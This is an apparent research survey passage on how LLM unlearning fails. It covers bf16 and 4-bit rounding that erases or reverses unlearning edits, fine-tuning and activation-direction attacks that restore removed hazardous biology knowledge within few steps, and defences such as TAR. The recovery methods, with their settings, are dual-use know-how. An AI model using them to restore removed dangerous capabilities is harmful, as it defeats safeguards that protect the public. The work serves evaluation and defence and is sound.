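Some edits never reach the model that people use. Proud and Fram's training runs kept weights in fp32, but developers usually publish and run models in bf16. This format has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values is wider for larger weights. Suppose a weight *w* already has a bf16 value and training adds Δ*w* to it. Saving the result rounds it to the nearest available value. The change disappears if it is smaller than half a step:

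$$|\Delta w| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{step}(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 8}$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The rule is exact except when a weight at a power of two changes towards zero, because the step in that direction is half as wide.

A weight of 0.0123 is stored in bf16 as 0.012329, the closest available value. Between 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) and 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156), neighbouring bf16 values are 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.000061, apart, so an update to the stored weight smaller than half that step, about 0.00003, is lost in rounding. For example, adding 0.00001 gives 0.012339, which rounds back to 0.012329. Adding 0.0001 gives 0.012429, which rounds to 0.012451, a slightly larger change than the original update.

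Half a rounding step is between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight. Most of the one-direction deletion described above would survive rounding because it changes a typical weight by 1.6%, but the changes from very gentle fine-tuning might not. An update of 0.00001 would also survive on a weight of 0.001, where half a step is 0.000004, so rounding tends to erase changes to large weights and keep changes to small ones.

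Proud and Fram noticed the effect while removing Perl from Qwen3-8B. In single runs of SimNPO and of gradient ascent with a retain loss, they compared each model during training with its saved bf16 copy. The drop in the probability of correct Perl programs was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the copies. A follow-up with four unlearning methods was inconclusive, partly because one of the edits had barely changed the model even before rounding.

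The results were clearer for attacks. Starting from a model that had lost much of its Perl skill, Proud and Fram fine-tuned it to bring the skill back, with five learning rates (the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights) and four amounts of training data. They tested every attacked model on 75 Perl problems, once in fp32 and once in 16-bit form, and calculated how much of the recovery was lost:

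$$\text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{A_{16} - R_{16}}{A_{32} - R_{32}}$$

*A* is the share of programs that work after the attack, *R* is the share that worked before it, and the subscripts give the number of bits. For example, if an attack raises the share from 20% to 50% in fp32 but only from 20% to 26% in 16 bits, 80% of the recovery is lost.

At the gentlest setting, with 8 examples and a learning rate of 0.000001, the loss was 82%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 107%. The loss can exceed 100% because the 16-bit model sometimes did slightly worse after the attack than before it. A smaller check on Harry Potter facts in another model gave a similar loss of 90%. At learning rates of 0.00001 and above, the attacked models kept almost all of their measured recovery. Rounding is therefore no defence, because an attacker can use a higher learning rate.

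Testing in 16 bits rounds the stored weights and also makes the model's calculations less precise, which may account for part of the 82%. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but rounding the stored weights probably explains much of the 82%, because the settings in which it erased more of the weight changes also tended to lose more of the recovery (a rank correlation of 0.85 over 13 settings). However, the number of erased changes alone does not reliably predict the effect on behaviour. In a separate test on models trained to report tampering, rounding erased more than a third of the changes with little effect on behaviour.

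### When most of a fine-tuning run disappears

Rounding can do far more damage in ternary models, whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and +1. During fine-tuning, the model keeps a more precise number behind each weight, and the weight changes only when that number crosses a threshold. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, examined the software that three laboratories provide for turning these numbers into a finished model, and found that all three round the numbers to bf16 along the way. If fine-tuning has pushed a number only just past its threshold, rounding can move it back and cancel the change.

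Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned three ternary models on school-level mathematics problems. For a version of Falcon-E with about a billion weights, they used a very low learning rate, and 91% of the weights that became non-zero had crossed the threshold by less than a quarter of a bf16 step. Rounding reversed 96% of these changes. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 0.8% when only answers in the trained format counted. When the last number in the reply counted as the answer, accuracy fell only to 47.1%, still well above its level before fine-tuning. The model had therefore mainly lost the trained answer format rather than the ability to solve the problems.

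In another model, BitCPM, rounding reversed 95% of the changes. Sahai and colleagues chose the low rate to study weights near the threshold, and they do not present it as typical. At the rate Falcon-E's developers recommend, rounding reversed only 0.6% of the changes and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Writing the trained values of −1, 0 and +1 directly into the finished model also avoided the problem. These experiments concern mathematics, not unlearning, but rounding could also reverse a gentle unlearning edit after a developer had tested it, leaving the published model with the knowledge the edit was meant to remove.

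### Unlearned text that returns after 4-bit compression

Many people compress a downloaded model to 4 bits per weight so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This is also called quantization. In its simplest form, the program takes a block of weights, finds the largest one, and rounds every weight to a multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

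*N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 0.1, the step is 0.0125 with 4 bits and 0.0008 with 8 bits. A weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.0125 in 4-bit form, as does every other weight between 0.00625 and 0.01875. An edit would have to move the 0.0123 weight by about half its size to change its 4-bit value.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that compressing a model can bring back text it had apparently forgotten. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model with 7 billion weights memorises news articles or the Harry Potter books and then has to unlearn them. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the original text, where 100 is a perfect match.

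| Model | Before compression | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which had memorised the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on retain text close to the original's | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with an ordinary retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
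| NPO, keeping predictions on retain text close to the original's | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Across the methods with a retain loss, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave about the same result as simple rounding on the news articles.

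Compression hardly changed the score of the retrained model, which served as a control, so it does not create knowledge that was never there. In most cases, the unlearned models also regained some of their damaged general knowledge after compression, as one would expect if they had moved back towards the original. A user who compresses a model to run it on a laptop could undo the developer's unlearning by accident, without access to the forget set.

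Zhang and colleagues also report that RMU failed in this way, with its score rising from 14.2 to 50.5. That result is weak evidence against RMU, because the edit had broken their model, which scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to retain, and compression partly repaired the damage.

The small size of the edits may explain why unlearned knowledge returns after 4-bit compression. Unlearning methods use low learning rates and a retain loss to protect other abilities, so they change each weight only slightly. Most weights then round to the same 4-bit value as before, and the compressed unlearned model closely resembles the compressed original.

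### Weights that never moved

This explanation leaves out the weights near the edge of an interval. Suppose an edit raises every weight by 0.0001 and the 4-bit step is 0.0125. If the weights are evenly spread within their intervals, one in 125 is close enough to the edge to cross it. Each of those moves by a full step, which is 125 times the intended change. The average change is therefore still 0.0001, and over billions of weights the errors largely cancel. For this reason, Yuan and Yuan (2026) argue in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that small edits spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding.

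Yuan and Yuan traced the recovery that Zhang and colleagues observed to the training code, which stored the weights in bf16 and so rounded them after every step, not just when the finished model was saved. In fp32, ten steps of 0.00001 would raise a weight from 0.0123 to 0.0124. In bf16, rounding erases each step before the next one is added, so the weight stays the same. They found that 83% of the weights were exactly the same at the end of training as at the start.

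Training could still change only the small weights, for which half a bf16 step is less than a typical training step. At this learning rate, those were the weights smaller than about 0.004 in magnitude. In a block whose largest weight is 0.1, 4-bit rounding sets every weight between −0.00625 and 0.00625 to zero. All the weights that unlearning had changed were inside that interval both before and after the edit, so rounding erased the edit. With 8 bits, the range from −0.004 to 0.004 covers about ten rounding intervals, so much of the edit survives.

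To test this, Yuan and Yuan repeated the unlearning of the news articles with NPO and changed only the rounding. They used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random but is more likely to pick the nearer value. An update of 0.16 steps then has a 16% chance of moving the weight by a whole step, so small updates accumulate correctly on average. After 4-bit compression, the score for continuing the articles was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding, averaged over three runs.

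Those models had trained so long that they had forgotten too much, which might have hidden a recovery. Yuan and Yuan therefore compared models that had stopped much earlier. Compression raised the score by 24.9 points when the edits were made with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points when they were made with stochastic rounding. But the edits made with stochastic rounding were about 79% larger, so their size may explain part of the improvement.

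This is strong evidence that the training code caused most of the recovery in these experiments, but correcting the code does not make unlearned models safe to compress. With an especially coarse form of 4-bit rounding, stochastic rounding during training prevented only 30% to 50% of the recovery. The problem is also common, since five of the seven public collections of unlearning code that Yuan and Yuan checked stored weights in bf16 by default on a single graphics processor. One of them keeps fp32 copies when it runs on several processors, so two researchers using the same program could reach different conclusions about compression. Far fewer weights froze in the code they examined for WMDP, between 1% and 22% depending on the learning rate, which suggests that results about memorised text may not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

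### Later results and proposed fixes

Other studies have found anything from a large recovery to none. Abitante and colleagues describe 4-bit compression as a threat to unlearning, but their figures for ordinary unlearning on the same benchmark show little recovery. For example, a model trained using gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss scored zero on continuing the Harry Potter books before and after compression, and its score on questions about them fell from 36.3 to 28.8. Several of their other models had forgotten so little that there was little left to recover.

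*KUDA* (2026), which presents a method that alters activations, reports no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge on MUSE or WMDP. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports that forgetting survived on MUSE, but *DurableUn* (2026) found recovery when it rounded the LoRA adapters that carried the unlearning. For gradient difference, the forget-set score rose from 0.008 to about 0.15. This result applies to the adapters themselves, and a model with the adapter merged into its weights behaved differently.

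In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested six methods for unlearning hazardous biology on Llama-3.1-8B. After gradient-based unlearning, compression raised WMDP accuracy by up to 5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 6 to 7 according to its introduction. The methods that withstood compression had mostly changed the model very little.

Most of the proposed fixes make the edit larger where it matters:

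| Approach | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set |
| Abitante and colleagues | a low-rank edit with a higher learning rate, merged into the weights before compression |
| Sadhu and colleagues | a minimum size for every change, within a small set of layers |
| Yuan and Yuan | stochastic rounding or fp32 weights during training |

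The higher learning rate worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the Harry Potter books. With NPO and an ordinary retain loss, the score for continuing passages was zero both before and after compression. But the side effects could be severe. With gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The method was also sensitive to its settings.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) likewise concentrates the edit in a few layers, and reports that a larger share of the changed weights then cross into a different 4-bit interval. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) instead trains the model's raw output scores on forget examples to differ from the original model's by at least a set margin, so that a difference remains after rounding.

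Lang and colleagues also found that models trained with cruder versions of Adam and of simpler gradient descent, which use only the sign of each gradient, withstood 4-bit compression better than models trained with ordinary Adam. Both groups of models were in the same region of solutions, so a difference in region cannot explain the advantage. One possible reason is that sign-based steps are all the same size, so fewer of them may be small enough to vanish in rounding.

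Larger changes conflict with the need to limit collateral damage. Sadhu and colleagues estimate how far gradient ascent can move each weight if the retain loss may rise by no more than 0.02. If *n* weights change and *F* measures how sensitive the retain loss is to a typical one of them, the limit on each change is about

$$|\delta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.02}{n\,F}}$$

With all 8 billion weights and *F* at about 1, the limit is 0.0000022, roughly 380 times smaller than the narrowest 4-bit interval in that model. Within the same limit, an edit could change only about 57,000 weights, or less than 0.001% of them, by the width of an interval. Sadhu and colleagues' method edits about 3% of the weights, then enlarges every change that is too small. After compression, the model's WMDP score fell by a further 4 percentage points. In principle the enlargement guarantees that each change survives,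 but their code estimates interval widths only to within a factor of ten, so the guarantee is looser in practice.

The conflict is less severe if Yuan and Yuan are right that many small changes can survive together. An edit would then not have to move each weight into a new rounding interval, provided that the training program had recorded the small changes. They advise checking what share of the weights moved during training, which takes almost no effort. A developer would still have to repeat the tests of forgetting on compressed copies, because whoever downloads the model decides which format to run it in.

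## How little fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge

Someone who downloads an unlearned model can train it further. Li and colleagues knew when they published RMU that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could undo it, but an attacker who already has all the papers in that set has less need for the model. Later experiments restored most of the knowledge with far less data, which was often harmless.

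### Eight methods against eleven attacks

The broadest comparison is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight stages of each, which gave 64 models. A published version of TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, brought the total to 65. They ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting its least important weights or fine-tuning it.

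For each method, Che and colleagues report the saved stage with the highest unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{D_{\text{WMDP}} - D_{\text{general}}}{0.70 - 0.25}$$

*D*WMDP is the drop in the share of WMDP biology questions that the model answers correctly, and *D*general is the drop in a weighted average of three tests of general ability. The score is *D*WMDP minus *D*general, divided by the gap between the original model's WMDP accuracy and that of blind guessing. A model would score 1 if its accuracy on hazardous biology fell to the level of guessing and it lost no general ability. ELM lost 0.46 on WMDP and 0.033 on general ability, so its score is (0.46 − 0.033)/0.45, or 0.95.

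| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology after unlearning | After the strongest prompt attack | After the strongest tampering | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | all |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |

The last column gives the share of the score lost in unlearning that tampering restored. For RMU, this is (0.57 − 0.26)/(0.70 − 0.26), or about 70%. For the other four methods, including gradient difference and RepNoise, it is between 84% and 93%. Some attacks will do well by luck, so taking the best of several inflates these figures, but only by a few points.

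The models edited with ELM and representation rerouting had the best unlearning scores, but fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge they had lost, so a good score did not show how easily the edit could be reversed. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but it had badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 for written conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance "unremarkable" for that reason.

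Testing with prompts alone would have made these methods look much better. The strongest of the five prompt attacks added 2 points to representation rerouting's score, while tampering added 40. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private prompt attack from the British AI Security Institute on 60. Che and colleagues therefore recommend that even companies that never release their weights test with fine-tuning, because it gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover.

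### Sixteen steps, or one

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods within 16 training steps. They state in the main text that every fine-tuning run stayed within that limit, but their appendix lists some runs of 25 or 50 steps, so the highest scores in the table may come from the longer runs.

The shortest run, a single fine-tuning step on harmless biology papers, raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. An increase of that size would take a model from 26%, which is about chance, to more than half of the questions correct.

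One fine-tuning step can restore this much knowledge probably because the unlearning also made the model worse at harmless biology, as RMU did with Zephyr-7B on virology. Such a model makes large errors on virology papers, and the quickest way to reduce them is to weaken the unlearning. Li and colleagues had seen the same effect when they included such papers in the retain set.

### Remembering or learning afresh

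Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by restoring knowledge that was still in the weights or by teaching it again, and a high score alone does not show which happened. Some of Che and colleagues' runs used papers from the forget set, which could have done either. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, has the same problem because its relearning test fine-tunes the models on the forget set itself. The new method also deteriorates under that test, but the result cannot show whether the knowledge was restored or taught again.

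If an attacker has to supply the facts for fine-tuning, the published weights add little to what that person already knows. The security risk is greater when fine-tuning on a few of the unlearned facts, or on none of them, restores the rest, because the attacker can then get knowledge from the weights that they didn't have before.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer had trained a model on that history and then made it forget the year. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the final weights which history the model had read. In symbols,

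$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where *Y* is the true answer, θ the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect independent facts, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out, so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. They make the model unlearn all the facts, fine-tune it on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and test it on the remaining 157. The fine-tuning cannot have taught the model those answers, so if it gets them right, it must have still had them after unlearning.

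They ran the test with Llama 3 8B on dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU subjects grouped so that they share little information, and on 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained material. Their measure was

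$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts. This measure somewhat overstates recovery, because blind guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the distance from guessing to the original, so most of the knowledge had still survived. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the dates.

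### Facts that stayed forgotten

The outcome was different for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger invented names, gave each a random year of birth, and taught these facts to the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. RMU again only hid the facts, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. That is close to no recovery, because a model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on this test, and the original model presumably knew nearly all of them.

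An earlier version of this experiment gave the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and correct the mistake. The corrected result is based on a single set of invented facts, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, which fine-tune a model on material before testing whether it can forget it, will tend to make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

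A negative result is informative only if the test can detect well-hidden knowledge. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The facts had to still be there, since the layers that stored them had not changed during unlearning. The researchers also trained the model to keep other birthdays, so that it could not just learn to hide all birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

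The test could still fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because uncovering some would not uncover the others. It is also unsuitable for skills such as Perl programming, because facts about Perl syntax are not independent and practice on one program helps with the next.

### Recovery from harmless text

An attacker may not need harmful data to restore unlearned knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten texts from the retain set, which consists of harmless biology. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. The RMU version scored 29.9% before the fine-tuning and 61.6% after it. A version unlearned with NPO went from 29.5% to 52.7%. MMLU scores dropped by less than two points in these ten-text runs. With 1,000 harmless texts, every version recovered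 completely.

Ten papers on ordinary biology cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without training, by blocking one direction in the activations at each layer of the RMU model. Its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The earlier experiment that blocked only two directions left part of the loss unexplained, and much of that part was probably also suppression.

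For comparison, Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same topics. Fine-tuning it on ten harmless texts raised its score from 27.9% to 57.0%, so refusal training resisted fine-tuning slightly better than RMU but worse than NPO. This result weakens the main argument for unlearning, which is that it should be harder to undo than refusal training.

These scores are all from multiple-choice tests, but fine-tuning can also restore a model's ability to write answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background from the articles. They checked that the paragraphs answered none of the test questions. After fine-tuning on these paragraphs, the unlearned models wrote answers to 70 questions without seeing any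 options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Zephyr-7B | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on background text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

The original model's average grade was 5.92. The grades measure how relevant and useful an answer seems, not whether an expert would find it correct, so part of the gain may only be a return to fluent writing. Hu and colleagues made these edits with low-rank adapters, which they found easier to reverse than changes to all the weights. With RMU, by contrast, they could easily restore the multiple-choice score but could not get the model to complete sentences correctly again. High multiple-choice scores after an attack on RMU may overstate what the attacker can get out of the model.

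Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology restores unlearned biology knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text returned RMU and ELM models to their original WMDP biology scores. *Beyond Forgetting* found full recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of related texts, but none after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. The amount of training or the unlearning method may explain the disagreement. The method may matter because the new one in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than RMU did, although it did not withstand fine-tuning on biology papers.

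### Topic or sentence form

Fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back unlearned facts that the text does not contain. Hu and colleagues suggest this happens because unlearning makes each word of a forbidden text less likely but leaves the links between the words in place. To test this, they trained a model on long lists of English first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They made it forget the lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". Both words became more likely. The pair returned in every test when it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once.

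Other training texts worked less well. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back 9% of the time, no more than gibberish did. Lists of English women's names brought it back 20% of the time, although they included neither name. Apparently, training text restores more when it looks like the forgotten text, even if it is about something else.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this resemblance in form matters more than the topic. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark in which text on the forgotten topic had seemed to restore knowledge best. BLUR's training sets differ in size, so models trained on the larger ones had taken more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In models that had forgotten Harry Potter, fine-tuning on meaningless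 filler text restored the knowledge about as well as fine-tuning on descriptions of him.

They then separated topic from form on TOFU. Their models had to forget the full names of certain invented authors. One training set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for full names in the usual wording, but about different authors. The measure of resemblance was

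$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

The name questions about other authors averaged 0.45 for similarity in wording to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. Fine-tuning on the name questions recovered more names with all three unlearning methods tested. At one stage of gradient ascent, it recovered names after only a few updates, while fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors recovered none, however long it ran.

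Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning suppresses the wrong words. Every answer in this part of TOFU begins with something like "The full name of the author is", and only the last few words contain the name. Because the opening is the same in every example, the updates accumulate on it, and the researchers found that unlearning raised the model's error proportionally more on the opening than on the names. Any training that restores the opening then lets the model produce the name.

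If that is right, varying the wording of the forget set should help. Yoon and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, which lowered the set's similarity to the other name questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased set, fine-tuning on those questions no longer brought back any names. The model also scored higher on authors it was meant to remember, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16, because forgetting took fewer steps.

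This is good evidence about TOFU, where every question follows a template and the model learned the facts by fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for hazardous biology, because research papers have no shared opening phrase, and BLUR's three training sets for WMDP scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 on similarity, too close together to settle much. Topic may still matter. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives conditions under which training on text about a related subject would move a model back towards the forgotten material, though its theory also covers only facts added by fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead attributes the fragility to unlearning edits that mostly change the strongest directions in the activations, which later training easily restores.

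### A case where the right answer is known

With a language model, it is hard to say how much recovery would be acceptable, because even a model that had never read the forget set might learn or infer some of it during fine-tuning. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided the problem by working with small image classifiers, which they could afford to retrain from scratch. They ask that a fine-tuned unlearned model do no better on the forget set than a retrained model after the same fine-tuning:

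$$A_f\big(\text{tune}(\theta_{\text{unlearned}})\big) \le A_f\big(\text{tune}(\theta_{\text{retrained}})\big)$$

*A*f is accuracy on the forget set, and a labelled θ stands for the weights of the model named in the label. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from a collection of 50,000 images. Unusual pictures were necessary because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it was trained on that picture.

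The retrained model got just under half of the 500 pictures right. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level, so by the usual test they had succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set alone. The retrained model's accuracy did not change, but that of several unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. The retain set could not have taught them the unusual aeroplanes, or the retrained model would have improved too.

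This is the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge dormant, but it is weaker evidence of how little training is enough to restore it, since the models went through the retain set ten times. Using new images in place of the retain set weakened the effect. The models whose weights had moved furthest from the original's resisted recovery best, but they also tended to classify new images less accurately. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), fine-tuning image generators on unrelated concepts can similarly bring back an erased one.

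### Getting a skill back

Most of this evidence concerns facts, but harmful work also takes skill. The five Perl models that Proud and Fram edited cleanly at a single layer all regained at least half of their lost performance after fine-tuning on 8 examples. A model that had only just met the removal target would have gone from solving 41% of the problems to solving about 68%.

Fine-tuning on eight programs cannot teach a model a programming language from scratch. However, these models could still write some working Perl before the fine-tuning, as well as Python and Bash, so the experiment cannot show how much of the old Perl ability was recovered and how much was relearned with the help of what remained. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants working programs.

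In Proud and Fram's rounding experiment on Perl, only 13 of the 20 attack settings produced a measurable recovery in all three repeats. The other seven were all among the more aggressive settings, where large updates probably damaged the model. On film-director facts in a smaller model, their attacks recovered less than half of what RMU had removed. They took this as a sign that the attacks were too weak for judging other methods, not that RMU had worked.

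### What an attacker still needs

An attacker needs some skill as well as a copy of the weights. Recovery depends on the right amount of training, and too much can reduce it. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, recovery declined after 40 steps. Researchers can choose the best of many runs because they have the test answers. An attacker without the answers has to compare runs in other ways, such as by asking about facts that are easy to look up, and will not always pick the best one.

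The main experiments used language models with at most about 8 billion weights, and Che and colleagues' comparison used only one of them. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, and nobody has shown whether unlearned knowledge is easier or harder to restore in them. Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore only what the original model knew. A Zephyr model restored to 62% on WMDP is no more dangerous than the ordinary Zephyr, which anyone can download. The results therefore matter most for a developer whose original model was too dangerous to publish.

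These obstacles are small for anyone who has fine-tuned a model before. Harmless biology text is free, and a run of a few steps takes little compute. Some people may undo the unlearning by accident, for example by fine-tuning a model on medical or laboratory text.

A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, reapplying a stored copy of the unlearning edit still lowered the WMDP score of models trained directly on the forget set. With open weights, the person who did the fine-tuning would have to reapply the edit.

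## Unlearning as the baseline for sturdier methods

Since 2024, several research groups have proposed safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning, and most use RMU or NPO as the baseline. The clearest measure of progress is how much more fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. Some studies instead give every model the same fine-tuning and compare the scores afterwards.

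### Simulating the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance). Ordinary unlearning measures the forget loss at the current weights. TAR measures it on a copy that the program has just fine-tuned on hazardous text:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

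Here *a* is a simulated attack of 64 training steps, and *a*(θ) is the weights it produces. *L*TR is low when the attacked copy still does badly on the hazardous text, and λTR sets how much this counts. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates it by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and makes 750 of these updates.

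The choice of *L*TR made a big difference. With gradient ascent, the attacked copy's error rose sharply in the first few steps of each attack and then fell again, so a slightly longer attack still worked. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding predictions spread evenly over all tokens, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

They then attacked versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 26 ways, by default with 500 fine-tuning steps. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the last column is an average over the attacks.

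| WMDP subject | Method | Unrelated MMLU subjects | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

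On biology, the attacks restored on average about 86% of what RMU had removed and 17% of what TAR had removed. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU, and Che and colleagues gave it an unlearning score of only 0.09 because of such damage. The averages overstate TAR's robustness, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not used.

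MUDMAN, the method for which Sondej and colleagues developed disruption masking, also uses a simulated attacker. It trains a single attacker alongside the main model and periodically replaces it with a fresh copy. Sondej and colleagues suggest this might help because unlearning soon deactivates the parts of a model that hold a skill, and training can barely change inactive parts because their gradients are close to zero. The simulated attack reactivates those parts, so training can continue to erase them. MUDMAN also rescales each unlearning gradient to a constant length, because the gradients shrink late in training. In their smallest model, this rescaling raised the error on Python code after relearning from 4.80 to 8.51.

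Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%, but their version of TAR leaves out its initial safeguard, so the figure compares MUDMAN with only the core of TAR. Simulated attacks made no difference when the researchers tried to remove a tendency towards cruelty instead of a skill or a body of knowledge.

### Flatter losses and weaker directions

Sharpness-aware unlearning replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a single small, worst-case change to the weights, which takes much less compute. Fan and colleagues added it to NPO and compared the result with ordinary NPO on Zephyr-7B. Both versions scored 26% on WMDP biology after unlearning. The next table shows their scores after fine-tuning on texts from the forget set.

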